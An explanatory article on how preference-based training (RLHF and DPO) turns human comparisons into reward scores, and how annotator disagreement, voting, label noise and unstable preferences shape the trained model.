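# Annotator disagreement and preference strength in preference-based AI alignment

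## How human comparisons become a training signal

Preference-based alignment methods train AI models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers apply these methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text and answers questions only incidentally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

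Part of that further training is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. Imitation works less well when nobody can write the ideal answer or when there is no single right one, as with a poem or the tone of a reply to someone in distress. People can often pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it themselves, and preference-based training uses this ability.

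Annotators, the people who judge model answers for training, make mistakes and disagree with each other, and they rarely record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. How this affects the trained model depends on the procedure used to train it on their choices.

### One pass through the procedure

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later chatbots built on, which OpenAI used to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

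The researchers hired about 40 contractors as annotators after a screening test. The annotators wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in). For each of 33,000 prompts, an annotator then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison is a preference label, a recorded judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score.

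In the last step, the language model generated answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. The annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

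### From preference labels to scores

What the score ought to measure is utility, a number for how good an answer is for a given person. Nobody observes utilities, only choices, so the reward model needs an assumption that links the two. Almost everyone takes it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

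Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half and large positive numbers to values close to 1.

Suppose annotators compare the same two answers 100 times and pick the first answer 80 times. Setting $\sigma$ of the score lead equal to 0.8 gives a lead of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, about 1.39. The fraction 0.8/0.2 is the odds of the first answer winning, so a difference in scores is the logarithm of those odds. An even split gives a lead of zero, and 95 choices out of 100 give 2.94. If all 100 choices favor the first answer, no finite lead fits best because a larger one always fits slightly better, so a penalty on extreme scores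 is needed to keep the lead finite.

To find the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the reward model fits the labels badly. For one label it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\theta$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model. Training lowers the average of this over all labels. In the example, 80 labels point one way and 20 the other. A lead of zero gives an average loss of 0.69, a lead of 1.39 gives 0.50, and a lead of 3 gives 0.65, so the best fit is the lead that reproduces the 80/20 split. The twenty dissenting labels leave one trace, which is that the lead is 1.39 and not something larger.

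Developers seldom collect a hundred labels on one pair. The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model whose last layer is modified to output a single number, and it generalizes from each comparison to similar ones. The preference frequencies it learns therefore come from many similar pairs.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted choices or the best policy. The labels therefore carry no information on whether a good answer to a medical question matters more than a good answer to a request for a limerick. InstructGPT's developers had to set the zero point by hand, and they put it at the average score of the answers annotators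 had written.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training it simply to score as high as possible goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of answer that annotators compared, and a policy under pressure drifts towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

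$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over the answers that $\pi_\theta$ generates. It is zero when the two policies are the same. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the divergence more heavily.

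This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, equally probable under the reference policy.

| Annotators who pick the first answer | Score lead | Policy gives the first answer, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
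|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 in 100 | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80 in 100 | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 95 in 100 | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

When β is below 1, training enlarges the majority among annotators. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes a policy that gives the minority's answer about one time in sixty. Real training runs stop short of this exact solution, but they move toward it.

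Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, runs the formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

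$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction divides the answer's current probability by its probability under the reference policy, and β times the fraction's logarithm serves as the score. Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, giving most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment control, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF with the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and much simpler to run. DPO changes little about how disagreement is handled, because it uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption as RLHF and aims at the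 same best policy, so the table above applies to it as well.

### Ordinal labels, cardinal scores

A preference label records which answer is better, which makes it ordinal feedback. Cardinal feedback also records how much better. Developers do collect something like cardinal feedback. InstructGPT's annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 when they evaluated the finished models, and Anthropic's early comparisons used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

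The resulting scores are still cardinal, so a lead of 2.8 counts for exactly twice as much as a lead of 1.4 in the training objective. Since no annotator supplied these magnitudes, they must come from how often people chose each answer and from the shape of the logistic curve.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the person judging, so one score has to fit everyone. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels were used in training. This small drop suggests that the groups' preferences had much in common. However, all the groups came from one screened pool of contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns the model with "a specific group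 of people" rather than with human values at large. Where people differ, the fitted scores still combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the scores do so by a known voting rule, the Borda count, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat training losses in general as unacknowledged rules for aggregating preferences.

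The Bradley-Terry model also treats every minority label as noise. It assumes that this noise is common when two answers have similar scores and becomes rarer as the gap between them grows. A logistic curve sets how quickly it declines. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes bell-curve noise instead. The choice matters most for lopsided pairs. An answer that wins 99 times in 100 has 3.3 times the score lead of one that wins 80 times under the logistic curve, but only 2.8 times under the bell curve. A single count of 80 to 20 can't show which model is better, because both fit it perfectly.

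Giving each response a single score makes the predicted preferences transitive. Suppose annotators pick A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1 in each case. The score differences add, so the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the model must predict that A beats C 94% of the time. If annotators actually prefer C to A, their preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

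The assumption that seems hardest to defend is that frequency of choice shows strength of preference. If eighty annotators find a recipe slightly more pleasant without its allergy warning, while twenty who have allergies find that version far worse, the version without the warning gets a lead of 1.39. If a hundred annotators all prefer a reply without a small typing error, but none of them minds much either way, the corrected reply gets a far larger lead. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but it gives the typing error more weight than the allergy warning, even though the people concerned care more about the warning.

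Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two options, their preferences are transitive, a small change in probabilities doesn't flip a firm preference, and an irrelevant element common to two gambles doesn't change which one they choose. Lambert holds that RLHF data meets essentially none of these conditions, because preferences shift while people label and depend on how the interface frames the question. Even if he is too pessimistic about individuals, the theorem applies to one person at a time, not to a score shared by eighty people and twenty who disagree with them. Lambert also calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. This is compatible with his criticism, because a model can predict most labels decently and still misrepresent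 the cases where people disagree or some care more than others.

### Where human comparisons enter training now

In 2022 this stage of training centered on preference labels, but by 2026 they are one of several training signals. The largest addition is the automatically checkable reward, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. Lambert traces the shift through published training recipes. The 2024 recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 checkable prompts. The DeepSeek R1 recipe relied mainly on checkable problems and added reward models trained on preferences at the end, for general use. In Lambert's account, the preference stage now largely shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

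Some training uses no comparisons. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs that train a model to use software tools. The reward is the share of required criteria the model meets, minus deductions for forbidden content and unrequested side effects. This reward is cardinal from the start, and the runs use no KL term.

For open-ended answers, training still relies on human labels, but often indirectly, through a reward model trained on them. The chip maker NVIDIA documents this in unusual detail. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its researchers trained a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing out an assessment, to match recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. The data were HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, some of the votes that visitors cast on the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic examples about safety.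 The researchers dropped the Bradley-Terry reward model because, according to the report, generative ones generalize better and are harder to game. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 preference pairs. About 40,000 come from HelpSteer3, whose annotators grade each pair from −3 to 3. Some pairs are artificial, made by having a strong model write a bad answer and pairing it with a good answer from a weaker model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative reward model compares every pair of answers that the policy produces for a prompt, so a limited number of human labels is used to produce a much larger number of machine judgments.

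Rubrics, written lists of criteria for grading an answer, can hide human comparisons in the same way. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the criteria, and rewards the model when its criteria rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to jointly train a model that writes the rubric and a model that applies it. Both methods learn criteria from comparisons, then use those criteria to grade answers.

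Written specifications are the remaining source. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, post-training aims at the values in a document called Claude's constitution, while paid workers still contribute "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Outsiders can't easily tell how the two trade off. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. Lambert points out that because companies keep their preference data closed, nobody else can check whether the labels, or the models trained on them, follow the spec.

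## How often annotators disagree, and why

In most published measurements, two annotators who judge the same pair of answers pick the same one between 60% and 80% of the time. If both picked at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates from about 63% to 77%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, and the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other on 73%. InstructGPT's developers reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied their training labels, and 77.3% in a second group that hadn't taken the screening test. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63% on some 320 examples, for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.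 Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Agreement depends heavily on the question. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness alone and 66.53% on safety alone. Some disagreement therefore seems to come from how people weigh one quality against another.

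The same agreement rate can also describe very different situations. If every comparison split annotators 84 to 16, two annotators picked at random would agree 73% of the time, because $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. The rate would be the same if 46% of comparisons were unanimous and the other 54% split evenly. The first case looks like a shared preference with occasional slips, while the second looks like a mix of easy questions and matters of taste. Telling them apart requires showing the same pair to several people, which the early projects rarely did. The summarization researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

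### Several annotators on the same pair

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons. Ties count as a third label, so this figure isn't comparable with the older ones. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats that rate as a lower bound because the selection favors easy cases.

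Averages can hide disagreement between annotators. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by expert labels and then by crowd labels, and got the same order. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of win rates, there is an 86% chance that at least one would change places. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so they don't benefit from this averaging.

Annotators disagree most visibly on open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to such prompts. Disagreement was high on many pairs, and on some the judgments were spread almost evenly across the scale.

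Published datasets can understate how often annotators disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset used to train several of the reward models described earlier, kept only the three judgments of each sample that agreed most with each other. The first release of its predecessor, HelpSteer2, left out samples with high disagreement.

### What annotators disagree about

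In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement using the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those left out of the HelpSteer2 release. MultiPref's annotators compare two answers directly and mark one as slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators score each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

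*Diverging Preferences* calls a pair of answers diverging if its annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. Three slight preferences for one answer and one for the other don't qualify, but the pair counts if the lone dissenter finds the other answer significantly better. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. The two datasets elicit preferences so differently that the gap between these figures is little evidence of a difference between their annotators.

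The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt |
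| Style | Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation |
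| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model lists some and the other rejects the idea |
| Refusals | Capability | 4% | 4% | A garbled sum that one model tries to interpret and the other calls impossible to evaluate |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos |
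| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% | Two answers to a question in algebra, each naming an algorithm made for another problem |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Reward models are known to generally give longer answers higher scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. They conclude that personal preferences cause most disagreements, and that more than 75% involve things like length, complexity or how to interpret a vague request.

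This conclusion is probably right in outline, but the method is biased towards it. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and didn't interview the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader who looks for a reasonable cause will usually find one, even where the real cause was that an annotator was tired or clicked the wrong button. No category covers such slips. The "errors" class is for mistakes in the answers, which some annotators miss and others forgive. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

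### What a majority vote erases

Most training pipelines don't use the individual judgments. Suppose five annotators judge two pairs of answers. All five prefer answer A in the first pair, while three prefer A and two prefer B in the second. A majority vote gives both pairs the same label, "A beats B".

If a reward model were trained on all five judgments, the score lead that best fit the 3–2 pair would be $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41, while the lead for the 5–0 pair would keep growing until a penalty stopped it. After the majority vote, training treats both pairs the same, and the two people who preferred B no longer affect the model.

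A single label per pair cannot show how divided annotators are on that pair, but a reward model can still recover the division from many similar pairs. If 60% of people would choose A on each pair, single labels from randomly chosen annotators split about 60 to 40, which gives A a reward lead of 0.41 (the log-odds of choosing A). Majority votes among five people split 68 to 32, which raises the lead to 0.77. For an 80/20 division, the votes split 94 to 6, and the lead doubles from 1.39 to 2.79. Voting therefore exaggerates the majority before training starts, and a small β in the training objective then exaggerates it again.

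One label per pair preserves the overall proportions, but it can't show which pairs were contested or whether the same people dissent each time. If 40% of annotators always want the shorter answer, the labels look the same as if every annotator wanted the shorter answer 40% of the time. But only the first population contains a group that the finished model will serve badly.

### How reward models and AI judges score contested pairs

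Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or every annotator's label as a separate example. They measured how strongly each model favored one answer on pairs it hadn't seen. They also gave these pairs to an AI judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, and counted how often it named a winner.

| Type of pair | Reward model, majority labels | Reward model, all labels | AI judge names a winner |
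|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 43% |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 76% |

The middle columns give the average probability that the reward model assigned to the answer it preferred. With majority labels, the model was as confident on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on all labels lowered its confidence, as expected, but by about the same amount on both kinds of pair. In HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower on diverging pairs (0.72) than on agreed pairs (0.75). The researchers also tried to predict disagreement from a narrow gap between the two answers' scores, but this worked slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer did better.

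The base model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, but other studies found similar results. *Artificial Hivemind* found that scores from six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges tracked average human ratings less closely where annotators disagreed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs from six datasets. One widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The correlation was almost the same whether or not the two answers were near-paraphrases. The exact values warrant some caution because the human benchmark is three people's guess about public opinion.

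An AI judge that always picks a winner also affects which models score well. Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, for its 50 most divisive prompts. In 21, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify a vague request, and that model lost five times. Models designed to ask for clarification first, or to refuse when a fair number of people would want them to, therefore lose points even though these policies are defensible.

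### Error or information

Engineers who treat disagreement as error worry that a reward model trained on wrong labels will learn the mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project, and at 3.6% in HelpSteer. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers. But HH-RLHF has only one label per comparison, so there is no way to tell from the dataset whether a suspicious label is a mistake or an annotator's sincere minority view.

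Combining annotators' labels makes sense when one answer is plainly wrong. If each annotator independently picks the correct answer 70% of the time, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. The summarization researchers saw a similar gain. The most common label among three annotators matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator's label. When the researchers discussed their own disagreements, agreement among them rose to about 95%. This suggests that one of them had often overlooked something, although colleagues who discuss a question also tend to converge.

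Voting among annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and annotators who don't check links would make the same error when voting. Discarding the annotators who agree least with the others is not a reliable fix either. In the summarization project, doing so did not improve the reward model, and most attempts to filter the data made the model less accurate.

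Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use the term human label variation for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences in outlook. They separate it from annotation errors such as misread instructions and careless clicks, which clearer guidelines and better interfaces can reduce. They say language researchers first discarded all variation as noise and later began to use it as a signal that improves models. They want developers to go further and preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Their proposals include recruiting annotators as carefully as surveys recruit respondents and publishing each annotator's labels instead of a consensus.

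The last two stages of this history rest on different kinds of claim. Experiments can test whether keeping individual labels improves a model's predictions, but whether variation deserves preservation for its own sake is a question of values. A developer could accept every number in *Diverging Preferences* and still choose to serve the majority. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings, such as courts, demand a single decision, though courts publish dissenting opinions beside the binding ruling. A chatbot asked about disciplining a pet also has to give one answer, but the user sees no dissent unless the answer mentions it. Xu and colleagues also concede that preserving variation costs more and that it is still hard in practice to tell variation from error. Some of the variation comes from individuals who give inconsistent answers, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes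 to measure this inconsistency.

Forced comparisons can also create disagreement between people who would accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of when Malaysia became independent. A person could accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The researchers asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged the three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so any method that keeps only the top answer discards at least one that most of the judges accepted.

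That percentage is weaker evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The case for real differences in outlook therefore has to rest on the reasons participants wrote down. Some participants gave coherent local or practical reasons for an answer that would have lost to the top choice, and a dataset that records only the winner of each pair leaves those reasons out.

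## Errors, unstable answers and answers without an opinion behind them

Some annotators would choose differently if they saw the same pair of answers again. A person who clicks the wrong button, skims an answer or has no opinion still produces a preference label that looks like any other. The effect of these labels on a reward model depends on whether the errors favor one answer or affect both equally.

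### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and each annotator has the same chance $e$ of recording the opposite of what they prefer. A wins a label when someone prefers A and records it correctly, or when someone prefers B and slips. The observed rate is

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the formula gives $q = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. The preferred response still scores higher, but its lead falls from 1.39 to $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75. Rearranging the formula gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so random flips shrink every majority by the same factor and can't reverse one as long as $e$ is below one half. If one label in five is flipped, even a unanimous preference appears as 80 labels out of 100, so no lead can exceed 1.39.

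Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose B contains a mistake that sounds convincing. If everyone checked, 80% would prefer A, but 40% of those people don't check and pick B, and nobody errs in the other direction. A's share drops to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so B now ranks above A, and collecting more labels only reinforces this wrong ranking in the reward model. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the crowdworkers who liked answers with dead web links made errors of this kind.

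### Subtracting the flips

A developer who knows $e$ can undo random flips by solving the formula for $p$, which gives $(q-e)/(1-2e)$. For the example, (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 returns the original 0.8. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the same correction into the DPO loss:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

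Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Take a pair where $y_w$ is truly the better answer. The developer sees the right label with probability $1-e$ and the reversed one with probability $e$, so the corrected loss averages

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)\big] + e\big[(1-e)\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w) - e\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)\big]}{1-2e} = \mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$$

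The reversed losses cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on a clean label. Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This guards against overconfidence but doesn't recover the original preference. On the 68/32 pair, it produces a lead of 0.44, which is further from the original 1.39 than the 0.75 produced without any correction.

The correction does not remove the whole effect of noise. For a simplified class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in average reward is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $e$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. Compared with labels that are never flipped, keeping that bound constant takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. At 0.5 the labels are random and the bound is undefined.

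In practice the correction can fail long before that, because nobody knows $e$. The proof assumes a known rate, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. But an 80/20 split can come from annotators who all prefer A and mislabel a fifth of the time, or from careful annotators of whom a fifth prefer B. If a fifth do prefer B and the developer assumes $e = 0.2$, the corrected share is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1, so the minority's preference disappears and A's lead grows without limit. Where annotators agree 73% of the time, as in several early projects, a flip rate of 16% would account for all of their disagreement. A developer who assumes 20% there leaves no room for real differences of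 opinion.

A single error rate for every pair is also unrealistic, since people miss subtle mistakes more often than obvious ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary from pair to pair. This fits the errors better, but having more adjustable rates also makes it easier for a developer to dismiss dissent as error.

A further problem arises when each pair has only one label. The ordinary DPO loss pushes less and less on a pair once the policy ranks it firmly in the recorded order. With the corrected loss, the push never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, which is one third at $e = 0.2$, and the loss has no lower limit. Opposing labels on similar pairs are supposed to counteract this push, but they can't if a large model memorizes individual labels instead of generalizing across them.

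Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that their corrected loss withstood added noise better than ordinary or conservative DPO, on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a safety dataset with up to 30% of its labels flipped. The conservative and corrected losses both slowed the decline in performance, but it was still noticeable at the higher rates. The paper's own method did best, so the comparison isn't disinterested. Both experiments also flipped labels at random, the one kind of error the correction is designed for.

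### No opinion to get wrong

All these methods assume that a true preference exists and that the label sometimes misstates it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. The paper, a later version of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, starts from sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

In 1964 Converse compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions, asked months apart. For many respondents on many issues, the correlation between the two sets of answers was close to zero. He called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant. When surveys add a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes greatly.

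Slovic's work on "the construction of preference", by contrast, describes people who do form a view, but only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may choose A over B and then give B the higher number on a scale. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. The mismatch between choices and ratings matters for datasets such as HelpSteer2, where Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting separate scores, because the same annotator might have given the opposite label in a direct comparison.

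Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types.

| Type | What the annotator does | Sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no view and answers because the task requires it | Answers differ when the same item returns later | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Ask more carefully, interpret with caution |
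| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task, doesn't read, or reads a criterion differently from others | Illogical answers to clear cases, or items that work differently in different groups | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude | Stable over time and wording, fits related views, predicts behavior | Use for training, and represent differences between people |

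Differences in how annotators interpret a criterion are the hardest to detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, yet all three would pass every test of consistency. To find the difference, researchers have to compare groups' responses to the same items or interview annotators about how they understood the word. A longer definition may not help, because its terms are open to interpretation too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking separate questions about specific qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Consistent with this advice, crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

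They also want developers to treat disagreement as a fault in the task when annotators interpret it differently, and as a reason for personalization when annotators have different values. These two causes are harder to separate than the table suggests. Someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support in an answer, and an instruction to judge only the information would then remove a real preference from the data.

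### The same person asked twice

Most preference datasets never show one person the same item twice, so nobody can check whether the answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a partial check. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people in many countries chat with language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked the same 100 annotators to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.
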